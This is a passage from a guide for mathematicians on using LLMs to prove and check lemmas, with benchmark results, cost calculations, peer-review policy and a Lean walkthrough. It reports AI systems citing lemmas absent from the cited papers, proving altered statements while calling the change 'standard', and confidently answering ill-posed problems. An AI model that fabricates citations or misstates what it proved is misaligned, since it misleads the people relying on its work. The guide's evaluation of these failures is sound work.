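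Two of the AI systems, one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, went wrong at this point. Both offered proofs for every p up to 1/3. Each proof relied on two lemmas attributed to published papers, but the referees could not find them there. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas, and one of ChatGPT's would have implied a form of a conjecture that is still open. A mathematician can often catch such a lemma by treating it as a new claim and asking an AI in a fresh session to refute it. Milojević and Sudakov had proved the claim only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that proving it for every p up to 1/3 would be very hard.

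The last step is to rewrite the proof in one's own words. Pixton complains that LLMs tend to bury a proof in unimportant details without indicating what matters. Rewriting makes the important parts clear again. It is also a second check on the proof, because rephrasing a step requires working out what it means.

### What First Proof measured in February and June 2026

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions that had come up in their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They already had a proof of at most five pages for each question, but kept the answers encrypted while others tried the questions, and released them after about a week.

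The many proofs submitted don't give a success rate, because nobody graded them formally or confirmed that the systems had worked without human help. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some were nearly impossible to vet. For some problems, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presents the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported AI solutions, still under audit, to two of the ten problems in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, and concluded that one prompt isn't enough. The organisers had also run their own tests, asking each question once. According to The Sociable, they got ten confidently worded proofs, two of which were correct.

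The organisers designed the next test to fix these flaws. Between March and May 2026, mathematicians submitted problems with complete proofs of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The contributors tried each problem on several LLMs for up to 30 minutes, and none of the models solved any of the ten problems the organisers chose. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists then graded the answers, two or three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

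| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first two columns count as passes, meaning that the mathematics is right or easy to repair. The organisers told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, but 22 of the 39 answers failed. ProofCouncil has nine answers because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from finishing one problem, and technical faults also affected Momus.

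ProofCouncil and the UCLA system are harnesses that call GPT-5.5 Pro many times. They cost between $36 and $951 per problem, compared with $8 to $16 for a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT did not, for $712 and $313. The UCLA system solved the same five problems as ChatGPT. It therefore makes sense to ask a single model first and pay for a harness only if the answer fails.

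The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems worked out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. On a problem about matroids, which generalise linear independence, ChatGPT wrote at length about easy material, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. Anyone checking an AI proof can therefore save time by reading the hardest step first, since they can skip the rest if that step fails.

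Some of the worst errors were hidden in citations. Larry Guth of MIT contributed a problem about maps between four-dimensional rectangles, and ChatGPT answered by citing a theorem that was essentially the statement to prove, supposedly from one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT cited a result that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for every one. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem, and the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake.

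Referees criticised the writing even in correct proofs. None of the answers to the two most geometric problems included a figure. The UCLA system used the word "admissible" throughout one proof without defining it, and in another it spelled out the trivial step (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. One reviewer wrote that a correct solution by ChatGPT followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". At least 11 of the 17 passing answers also had missing or wrong citations. Parts of ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about Möbius bands followed a paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, line by line and with the same labels, but the solution never cited it.

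### Newer results and harder problems

Results improved within four months. In October 2026 First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems, with proofs of up to twelve pages. Referees scored each answer between −1 and 1, and an average of at least 0.5 for correctness counted as a solution. Wrong proofs could score below zero, so a system could do better by not answering. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Between them, the five systems solved all ten problems.

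*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other results. MerLean, an academic harness, solved four problems, and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved none. Siege declined to answer five problems and was right on three of the five it attempted, so a user would have had only two wrong proofs to read.

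The citations and writing were still weaker than the mathematics. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the results into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed between June and October.

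These scores probably overstate how often an LLM will prove a lemma that a mathematician is stuck on. Someone had already solved every First Proof problem in a few pages, whereas a mathematician in the middle of a project doesn't know whether a short proof exists. Success is much rarer on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the results OpenAI released in October covered 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given an internal model, or about 9%. They estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three others within days because of a sign error, as Liu notes, and revised fourteen.

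In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each of 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 (Epoch AI, 2026), so such low rates go out of date quickly.

However, a typical bridging lemma is easier than the First Proof problems, which the organisers chose partly because several LLMs failed on them. Mathematicians can best estimate a success rate by tallying their own queries, including the failures, for one kind of lemma and one model.

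### Proving the lemma directly in Lean

In formal proof search, the mathematician states the lemma in Lean and leaves the proof blank. An LLM writes a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the LLM revises the proof until the kernel accepts it or the budget runs out. If the kernel accepts the proof, a person has to check only the formal statement, which a later section covers.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports the first large test of this method on open problems. Google DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, the 353 attempts cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per problem solved. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A much simpler agent, which only alternated between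 an LLM and Lean, later solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. Bridging lemmas should usually be cheaper to prove, because most are much easier than a problem that has stayed open for decades.

Low success rates matter less in Lean than for written proofs, because nobody has to read the failures. Partial proofs are useful too. An LLM can write a plan in Lean that reduces the lemma to smaller claims, and Lean shows which of these still lack a proof. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus could concentrate on the unproved claims without rechecking the whole argument.

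The method has two main drawbacks. The first is that writing the statement in Lean can take longer than writing it in English. If mathlib lacks some of the definitions, somebody has to build them before the search can start. Mistakes are common at this stage. *h1* (2026) reports Lean proofs of eight targets from a collection of formal conjectures, but had to correct the statements of two of them first. The second drawback is that a Lean proof seldom makes clear why the result is true, so somebody has to explain it to readers. According to Aarhus University, the mathematician Gergely Bérczi chose suitable problems for AlphaProof Nexus, validated its solutions and helped to rewrite its proofs in ordinary language.

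### When checking takes longer than it saves

Pixton describes losing time to an LLM. He asked it to prove a statement using an approach he suggested, and it produced a proof with four substantial steps. The first contained a small observation he hadn't made. The other three each depended on a lemma that was easy to believe but had a very sketchy or incorrect justification. Pixton spent a few days trying to understand these lemmas and get the LLM to repair them. He then gave up and replaced all three with a better argument of his own. In hindsight, he thinks he should have noted the observation in the first step and ignored the rest.

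The earlier estimate of when an AI saves time assumed that the mathematician keeps asking until an answer is right, and it left out the time it takes to write the question. For a mathematician who asks once and, if the proof is wrong, proves the lemma by hand, the average gain in hours is

gain = p × H − W − C

where p is the probability that the LLM's proof is right, H is the number of hours that a right proof saves, W is the time it takes to write the question and C is the time it takes to check the answer. The figures below are only illustrative.

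| Case | p | H | W | C | Gain | p needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short written proof | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Long written proof | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | −1.5 | 45% |
| Lean proof | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 10% |

The last column is (W + C)/H. Doubling the checking time turns a small gain into a loss, even though the LLM performs equally well. The Lean proof does best because a person checks only the statement, but that advantage shrinks if the statement is hard to formalise. If writing the statement in Lean takes two hours instead of half an hour, the gain falls to 0.5 hours, the same as for the short written proof.

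Rejecting wrong proofs quickly also increases the gain. If a correct proof takes two hours to check, but a wrong one takes half an hour to reject because the reader goes straight to the hardest step, the average checking time is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95 hours. The gain then rises from 0.5 to 1.55 hours. A time limit also reduces the time lost on wrong proofs. If Pixton had allowed himself two hours for the three doubtful lemmas, he would have lost at most one morning.

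This calculation leaves out two things. A failed proof can still contain a useful idea, as Pixton's did, though he says this is rare. A wrong proof can also pass the check, which may waste far more than ten hours if other results already depend on it. This risk grows with the number of lemmas. If each of ten lemmas has a 2% chance of containing an error that the author missed, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

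### When the lemma is the main idea

Sometimes an LLM's proof contains the main idea of a paper. In the clearest example, *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and OpenAI's Codex agents to prove five new results about Banach spaces. These are vector spaces, often infinite-dimensional, in which every vector has a length and every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges.

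One of the results extends a classical theorem of Elton and Odell. The theorem guarantees that every infinite-dimensional space contains an infinite sequence of vectors of length 1 in which any two are at least 1 + ε apart, for some fixed ε > 0. In a space over the complex numbers, it is natural to treat two vectors as the same if one is the other multiplied by a complex number of absolute value 1. The distance between two vectors is then the smallest distance such a multiplication can achieve. Mathematicians already knew that these distances could all exceed 1, but the excess might shrink towards zero along the sequence. The new proof shows that a fixed ε is always possible.

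Mathematicians chose all five problems for their difficulty, and the models searched for proofs without being given intermediate lemmas or a strategy. Acuaviva and Acuaviva then decided which outputs were worth checking, compared each claim with the original problem, verified the hypotheses of every cited result, fixed some minor mistakes and rewrote the arguments. They say many of the proofs the model presented as complete held up when checked. They don't give a success rate for the five problems, and nobody has checked the proofs in Lean.

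Like Ryu with his optimisation problem, Acuaviva and Acuaviva knew the field well enough to check the proofs, which is partly why they chose Banach spaces. Checking was still a large job, since the write-up of the last result, about the space L_p(L_1), is about fifty pages long.

This was more than routine help with lemmas. Acuaviva and Acuaviva say that the key ideas came from the models and that several of the results could have supported papers of their own. But the statement of a lemma doesn't always show whether its proof is routine. Before First Proof tested the AI systems in June, it asked the contributors what was new in their proofs and how hard the proofs had been. Their answers show that a short statement can be misleading about both.

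Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy contributed a problem about finite trees with a whole number attached to each vertex. The problem, which takes one paragraph to state and looks like a technical lemma, comes from their forthcoming paper on the Neumann–Zagier conjecture. Proving it took both of them four or five months of serious effort. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found an essentially flawless proof for $11. Guth's problem, one step in an unpublished paper, had taken him about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, but no AI system made substantial progress on it. The time a person needs to prove a lemma is therefore a poor guide to whether an LLM can prove it, and a proof that costs little to generate isn't necessarily a minor contribution.

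The shareholder problem shows that the main idea of a proof may not be in its technical work. Milojević and Sudakov's solution uses a random construction that they call non-trivial, but they say the important step was noticing a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. That conjecture is about how many subsets of a given size must have a non-negative sum when the whole list of numbers does. ProofCouncil proved new cases of the shareholder claim without finding the connection. If a mathematician had noticed the connection and used an LLM only for the construction, the LLM's help would have been routine, but an LLM that suggested the connection, even in one sentence, would have supplied the main idea.

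Mathematicians can copy First Proof's method by writing a few sentences about what is new in their argument before they ask the LLM anything. If they have to rewrite those sentences after reading its answer, the LLM has contributed more than a bridging lemma, and the paper should say so (a later section on disclosure covers the wording). The LLM's step is also part of the main idea if the paper's introduction would have to explain it for readers to understand why the theorem is true.

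## Reviewing a proof before and after submission

An LLM can criticise mathematics as well as produce it. Someone testing an idea needs quick feedback, while an author with a finished draft needs a thorough review. A referee who shows a submitted paper to an LLM may be breaking the journal's rules.

### Sanity checks on half-formed statements

Pixton finds LLMs poor at explaining other people's papers but good as what he calls sanity checkers. He uses one when his own thinking has led him to a statement that he doesn't fully understand. He may be unsure whether it is true, or he may believe two statements that seem to contradict each other. He wants to find out whether he has missed something simple, and doesn't expect a deep proof.

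In a simple example of such a conflict, a student remembers that a continuous function on an interval is bounded, then notices that 1/x is continuous between 0 and 1 but grows without limit near 0. The theorem holds only for intervals that include both endpoints, and an LLM will usually point this out at once.

Pixton tends to send his question just before a break. When he comes back, he glances at the reply to see whether the LLM has found a flaw in his setup, an easy counterexample or a short standard proof. He would check for these himself anyway, so he considers the benefit fairly low, but the process also takes little effort. It stops working if the LLM replies with a long argument based on deep theorems, because he would then have to check the argument.

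The wording of the question matters, because LLMs often go along with a false statement that the user presents as true. BrokenArXiv, a test on the evaluation platform MathArena, measures this tendency by asking models to prove false versions of claims from recent arXiv papers (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). Since no proof can exist, the LLM that grades the replies doesn't have to follow any difficult mathematics. It only has to decide whether the model claimed a proof, changed the statement, reported that it couldn't finish or rejected the statement. Some models add an assumption or reinterpret a concept and call the change "standard", but the changed statement sometimes still contradicts the original paper.

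Badly posed questions cause similar trouble. The mathematician Igor Rivin reported on his blog in May 2026 that more than half of the problems in one benchmark were not well posed, and that no model had pointed this out. The models filled in the gaps and gave confident wrong answers.

It is therefore better to ask the LLM "Is this true or false?" than "Why is this true?", and to have it first restate the claim with all its hypotheses so that the mathematician can compare the restatement with the original word for word. For a claim that matters, the requests for a proof and for a disproof should go into separate sessions. If the LLM confidently supplies both, at least one is wrong, and its confidence does not indicate which.

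### Checking a finished draft

An author with a complete draft should give the LLM one lemma at a time, together with the definitions and earlier results it uses. The best evidence for this is in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). In their method, an LLM rewrites a proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It then checks each module separately, assuming the earlier ones are correct.

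One of their examples is an AI-written answer to an olympiad problem. One step proved that a set S of numbers can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in S have the same sign, but S could be {1, −2}. In a long proof, the two passages may be pages apart, so the mistake is much easier to see when the earlier result is placed next to the lemma. Shorter inputs also help because LLMs tend to perform worse as the text gets longer.

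An LLM can change an argument while rewriting it, so Barkallah and colleagues have the LLM compare the new version with the original. Authors who split up their own drafts can avoid this problem by copying each statement exactly.

Asking an LLM for the weakest step in a proof, and why it might fail, gives it something to look for, whereas asking "Is this proof correct?" encourages it to say yes. For their hardest test, Barkallah and colleagues also told the model to check that every object is well defined, that every cited result applies, and that no counterexample exists. The model first checked whether the proof was about the right theorem. In a very small test in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), an automatic check for unproved claims presented as standard facts caught only half of the affected proofs. Authors can ask the LLM to list every claim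 that has neither a proof nor a reference, and then go through the list themselves.

The next step is to ask again in a fresh session, where the LLM can't see its earlier verdict. Using a different model is better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and running the same model three times found no more. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted necessary information. Psychology papers contain few proofs, but a missing case or an unstated hypothesis is also an omission, so authors should check for those themselves.

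Someone then has to check each flag by hand. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced the error-detection benchmark SPOT, warns that an LLM can correctly identify a wrong theorem but give an irrelevant reason. An author who rejects the reason may dismiss the flag and leave the error in place. It is therefore worth rereading the flagged result even when the reason makes no sense.

Finally, every repair needs its own check. If a repair leaves the statement of the lemma unchanged, only the new proof needs checking. If it adds a hypothesis or weakens the conclusion, every later result that uses the lemma also needs checking. A list of which results use which lemmas makes this quick.

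### The STOC 2026 feedback experiment

Google tried this kind of checking with authors preparing papers for STOC 2026, the Symposium on the Theory of Computing, where most papers consist largely of proofs. According to STOC's *Experimental Program*, authors could opt in by uploading a full draft by 1 November 2025, and the organisers aimed to return an AI report within 48 hours. Only the authors and organisers could see the report, so it could not influence the selection committee. The organisers promised not to store the drafts or use them for training. They also warned that the tool might wrongly flag steps that rely on folklore, meaning results that specialists know and often use without proof.

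The tool, now called the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), ran on an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) describes reports with a summary of the paper, a list of possible mistakes and improvements, and a list of minor corrections. Researchers had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the time the experiment ended.

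Google then ran a similar programme for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, compare the authors' answers to the two surveys:

| Answer | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
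| Paper became clearer or more readable | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Tool found a substantial gap in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |

A gap counted as substantial if it took the authors more than an hour to fix. The 11.6% at STOC is about 14 authors. Jayaram and colleagues consider this high, because referees rarely check a STOC submission's proofs in full and would probably have missed these errors. They attribute the higher ICML figure to lower standards of rigour at a conference that isn't mainly about theory.

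Some of the errors were serious. One author had overlooked a simple bug for months and had to change and add seven or eight pages to fix it. Another learned that the proof of a lemma was invalid, although the lemma was true and easy to prove. Jason Li of Carnegie Mellon University said that the fix for one technical error was easy but took two hours to write up.

False alarms were common too. More than four in ten STOC respondents did not rate the feedback as mostly factual, yet nearly all found it helpful, probably because authors can dismiss a bad comment quickly. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff report that the tool had trouble with complex notation and figures. Jayaram and colleagues report that it sometimes misinterpreted correct arguments and marked them as wrong. They say they are still working on that problem but have dealt with two other common complaints, misread PDF files and outdated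 knowledge.

The surveys are better evidence that authors liked the tool than that it finds most errors. Google built the tool and ran the surveys. The two surveys drew 857 replies for more than 4,700 reviewed papers, and authors who found the feedback useful may have been more likely to answer. The surveys also can't count the errors that the tool missed, since the authors don't know about them either. The programme has continued to spread, and the machine-learning conference ICLR has also offered PAT to its authors.

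### How many errors the models find

To measure how many errors a model misses, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. One source is arXiv, where authors often post corrected versions of their papers. The developers of the open-source K2-Horizon models used these corrections to build MathErrataBench (*K2-Horizon*, 2026), a set of 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. One is a theorem stating that an error shrinks like h⁴ as a step size h gets smaller, when expanding the formula gives only h³. Typos don't count. An issue is serious if a full repair needs an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result, or if no repair is known.

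Jayaram and colleagues selected 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, a dataset of errors taken from retractions and published corrections. The papers contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 arXiv papers whose authors later announced a mistake. They also used expert referees' reports on 16 AI-written answers from First Proof's June test, choosing answers on which the referees agreed.

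| Errors to find | System | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 717 issues in 200 preprints | GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | not scored |
| The 47 serious issues among them | GPT-6 Astra | 95.7% | not scored |
| 29 errors in 26 papers | Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked once | 55.2% | not reported |
| The same 29 errors | PAT, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | not reported |
| 109 errors in 100 arXiv papers | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | about 60% | several unmatched flags per paper |
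| 24 errors in 16 First Proof answers | GPT-5.5, module by module | 66% | 23% of flags |

The version of PAT in the table divides a paper into overlapping segments by theme, uses more computing power on the harder ones, and then combines the results while using Google to check for made-up papers and theorems. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, Gemini on its own accepted a false claim, but PAT found a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. All 29 errors were already public when Jayaram and colleagues ran the test, so the models may have been trained on some of the corrections, which can't happen with a draft that nobody else has seen.

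GPT-6 Astra's results on serious issues are impressive, but the model gives mathematicians a lot to read. It reported about 15 issues per paper, including an average of 2.8 of the 3.6 known ones. The benchmark doesn't show how many of the others were real errors. GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in only 92 of the 200 papers. All 11 models together found 645 known issues and missed 72.

On average, the 11 models found 53% of broken proof steps, 44% of missing or violated premises, and 35% of the places where the text claims more than the mathematics supports. The one serious issue that they all missed was of this last kind, which is a good reason for authors to compare the abstract and introduction with the theorems. Models also often miss small changes to formulas. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that the tool OpenAIReview found 47.3% of the errors planted in mathematical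 symbols, hardly more than the 45.8% found with a single prompt.

The First Proof row is the most direct comparison between an AI checker and expert referees, because the AI's flag counted only if it matched the referees' reason as well as the location of the error. The AI found about two thirds of the problems the referees had found, and about three quarters of its flags matched one of their objections. The same model found 54% when it checked the whole proof at once. The sample is small and includes only three correct proofs, so it can't show how often the checker would object to sound work.

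Models also rate the severity of errors differently from people. GPT-6 Astra matched the benchmark's severity, type of issue and affected result for only 42.0% of the 717 issues, so an LLM's labels are not a reliable way for authors to decide which flags to skip.

There is little direct evidence on false alarms in published mathematics. The nearest figure comes from *To Err Is Human* (2025), which checked 316 mistakes that an LLM had flagged in 60 published papers on AI and judged 263 of them (83.2%) to be real. The study included only papers in which the LLM had flagged something potentially substantive, and many errors in AI papers are easier to confirm than a gap in a proof.

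Errors in mathematics papers are common enough to make review worthwhile. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated checker on more than 65,000 arXiv mathematics papers. It reported errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of papers, depending on the field, and in seven papers by Euler. These rates depend on the checker, which can miss errors and report false ones.

### What a clean report is worth

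Suppose a paper has 40 lemmas, two of which are wrong. An LLM catches 80% of wrong lemmas and also flags 10% of sound ones. On average, it produces

2 × 0.8 + 38 × 0.1 = 1.6 + 3.8 = 5.4 flags

and only 1.6 of the 5.4, or about 30%, are real. If each flag takes a quarter of an hour to investigate, the author spends about 80 minutes, which is a good price for finding a wrong lemma before a referee does. But the chance that the LLM catches both errors is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so there is a 36% chance that at least one remains after the author has dealt with every flag.

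The share of flags that are real depends on how many errors the paper contains as well as on the model. If 20 of the 40 lemmas were wrong, the same LLM would raise 16 real flags and 2 false ones, so 89% would be real. This is one reason not to expect the First Proof test's 77% in a careful author's draft, since 13 of the 16 answers in that test were flawed.

As with literature searches, a second check adds little if it misses the same things as the first. Suppose a second model has the same success rates as the first and makes independent mistakes. Both then miss a given error with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance that at least one of the two errors survives falls from 36% to about 8%, though the author has to look at about nine flagged lemmas instead of five or six. If the second model misses exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 36%. Real cases lie in between.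 In the First Proof test, repeated runs on the same modules raised the share of errors found from 66% to only 71%.

Repeated runs can also flag far more issues than are worth checking. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time. After ten runs, the author has about 100 issues to check for, on average, one critical error.

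A report with no flags is reassuring about a single lemma but much less so about a long paper. Suppose each lemma has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the LLM doesn't flag it, that chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

If a paper has 40 independent lemmas, the chance that it contains at least one error is 87% before the check and still 37% if the LLM flags none of them. A clean report therefore justifies sending the paper to a colleague but doesn't replace the colleague's review. The report is even weaker evidence of correctness if the author told the LLM that the proof was correct or gave it the whole paper at once.

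### Refereeing somebody else's paper

Authors can generally show their own unpublished work to an LLM if their coauthors agree, though journals may ask them to declare it. Referees read others' work in confidence and have to follow the journal's rules. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) forbids referees for the society's journals to use AI tools to review a manuscript, and treats uploading one to such a tool in any format as misconduct. Referees may use AI to improve the wording of a report they have written, as long as they enter only their own text and tell the editor. The same limits apply to editors, who may use AI to polish their feedback to authors but not to review the paper.

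The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* leaves the decision to publishers. It asks referees to follow the publisher's guidelines and, where these allow AI, to be open about how they used it and take responsibility for any significant recommendation. It also asks mathematical societies to take the lead in writing such guidelines, so the rules may well change. A referee for any other journal should read its current policy, and if it doesn't mention AI, ask the editor before uploading anything.

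Other fields have gone further than mathematics. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add reports from a commercial AI reviewer, Refine.ink, to their journals' submission process. According to Jayaram and colleagues, the AI conference AAAI-26 produced a clearly labelled LLM review for every paper in its main track. Bans are hard to enforce. The detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written, against the conference's rules.

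The main argument for a ban is confidentiality. A referee who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot sends it to a company without the author's consent, and the manuscript may contain an unpublished idea that somebody else could use. The STOC experiment avoided this problem because the authors chose to take part and the organisers promised not to keep the papers. Referees could also avoid it by using a model that runs on the journal's or university's own computers. On MathErrataBench, the best model of this kind, GLM-5.3, found 42 of the 47 serious issues, though a model of its size needs expensive hardware. The London Mathematical Society's ban makes no exception for such models.

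The main argument for allowing AI is that there are too many papers for the available referees. Across all fields, arXiv received 284,486 new submissions in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, and submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 30% higher than in the same period of 2025. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, expects AI-generated proofs, even correct and well-written ones, to overwhelm a system that relies on volunteers. He suggests that journals could use AI to pick out submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. But he doesn't think AI can replace human referees, because refereeing is also how other mathematicians come to understand and accept a result.

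Any such filter will return some sound papers and pass some flawed ones. Suppose a journal returned every paper in which an LLM flagged a lemma, and the LLM wrongly flagged 10% of sound lemmas. A flawless paper with 40 lemmas would get through only 1.5% of the time. If the journal made the LLM cautious enough to wrongly flag only one sound lemma in 1,000, about 4% of flawless papers of that length would still be returned, and the LLM would probably catch fewer real errors. If it caught half of them, a paper with two wrong lemmas would pass about a quarter of the time, and a busy referee might trust the paper more because it had passed. A flag is therefore safer as a question for the author or referee than as grounds for rejection.

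Jayaram and colleagues point out that a referee who uses AI may end up checking its objections instead of the paper, and may defend a mistaken objection out of pride when the author replies. They suggest that journals which allow AI should let authors mark objections as hallucinated and ask for another look. Refereeing can also become harder when authors check their own papers with an LLM, because it removes the obvious mistakes that used to help referees spot a weak paper.

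Jayaram and colleagues also consider letting AI write some or all of the reviews while a person makes the decision, and eventually letting AI make the decision too. One reason they give is that human judgement is inconsistent. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about acceptance in 23% of cases, compared with about 35% if papers had been accepted at random. But they warn that authors could learn to game an AI reviewer, that human referees could lose their skills, and that papers might all be judged from the same point of view. The NeurIPS result is a weak argument for handing mathematics refereeing to AI, because those committees were mostly judging which papers deserved a place, whereas a mathematics referee also has to decide whether a proof is correct.

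## Translating a proof into Lean

A human or AI reviewer can overlook a gap in a proof, but Lean's kernel rejects any proof that has one, barring rare kernel bugs, which the next section covers. Someone must first translate the statement and its proof into Lean, though, and similar translations for older proof assistants took experts years. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* gives five years for the four colour theorem, six for the odd order theorem and eleven for the Kepler conjecture.

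AI has cut the time needed to formalise many results to days. In April 2026 Scott Armstrong, who works on differential equations at CNRS, did not expect to be formalising his own papers by the end of the year. By October he had formalised a 145-page paper in about 36 hours, he writes in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026).

### A short theorem, line by line

The earlier proof that two odd numbers add up to an even number is short enough to show in full in Lean:

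```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b + 1
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `import Mathlib` | Load mathlib, which defines "odd" and "even". |
| `theorem sum_of_odds (m n : ℤ)` | Name the theorem. It concerns any two integers m and n. |
| `(hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n)` | Assume that m and n are odd, and label these assumptions hm and hn. |
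| `Even (m + n)` | The claim: m + n is even. |
| `:= by` | The proof starts here. |
| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` | Since m is odd, take an integer a with m = 2a + 1, and label this equation ha. |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` | Do the same for n. |
| `use a + b + 1` | In mathlib a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. Propose a + b + 1 as r. |
| `rw [ha, hb]` | Replace m with 2a + 1 and n with 2b + 1. |
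| `ring` | Confirm by ordinary algebra that the two sides are equal. |

Each line after `by` is a tactic, an instruction for building part of the proof. If the `use` line had a + b instead of a + b + 1, the algebra in the last line would fail and Lean would report an error there. A person who trusts the kernel needs to read only the part up to `Even (m + n)`.

### From a paper to a checked proof

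The translation starts with the definitions and the main statement, because a mistake there spoils everything built on them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, distinguishes two ways of dividing the work with an LLM. In autoformalisation, the LLM writes nearly everything, and Taylor uses it to check quickly that a theorem is correct. In semi-autoformalisation, a person guides the definitions and statements, and Taylor uses this method to explore the structure of a long proof or a whole field.

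The next step is to write a blueprint, a plan that breaks the proof into lemmas and records which results each one depends on. Suppose the theorem is that the squares of two odd numbers never add up to a square. One lemma is that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, since (2a + 1)² = 4(a² + a) + 1. Another is that every square leaves remainder 0 or 1. The sum of two odd squares leaves remainder 2, so it can't be a square.

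In Lean, each lemma begins as a statement with the word `sorry` in place of its proof. Lean accepts this placeholder with a warning, so one agent can prove the theorem from the two lemmas while others are still proving the lemmas. But an agent can also use a false lemma this way. If the first lemma left out the word "odd", Lean would let an agent deduce that two squares never add up to a square, although 3² + 4² = 5². The mistake would be noticed only when nobody managed to prove the lemma. It is therefore worth looking for counterexamples to every statement in the blueprint before anyone works on its proof.

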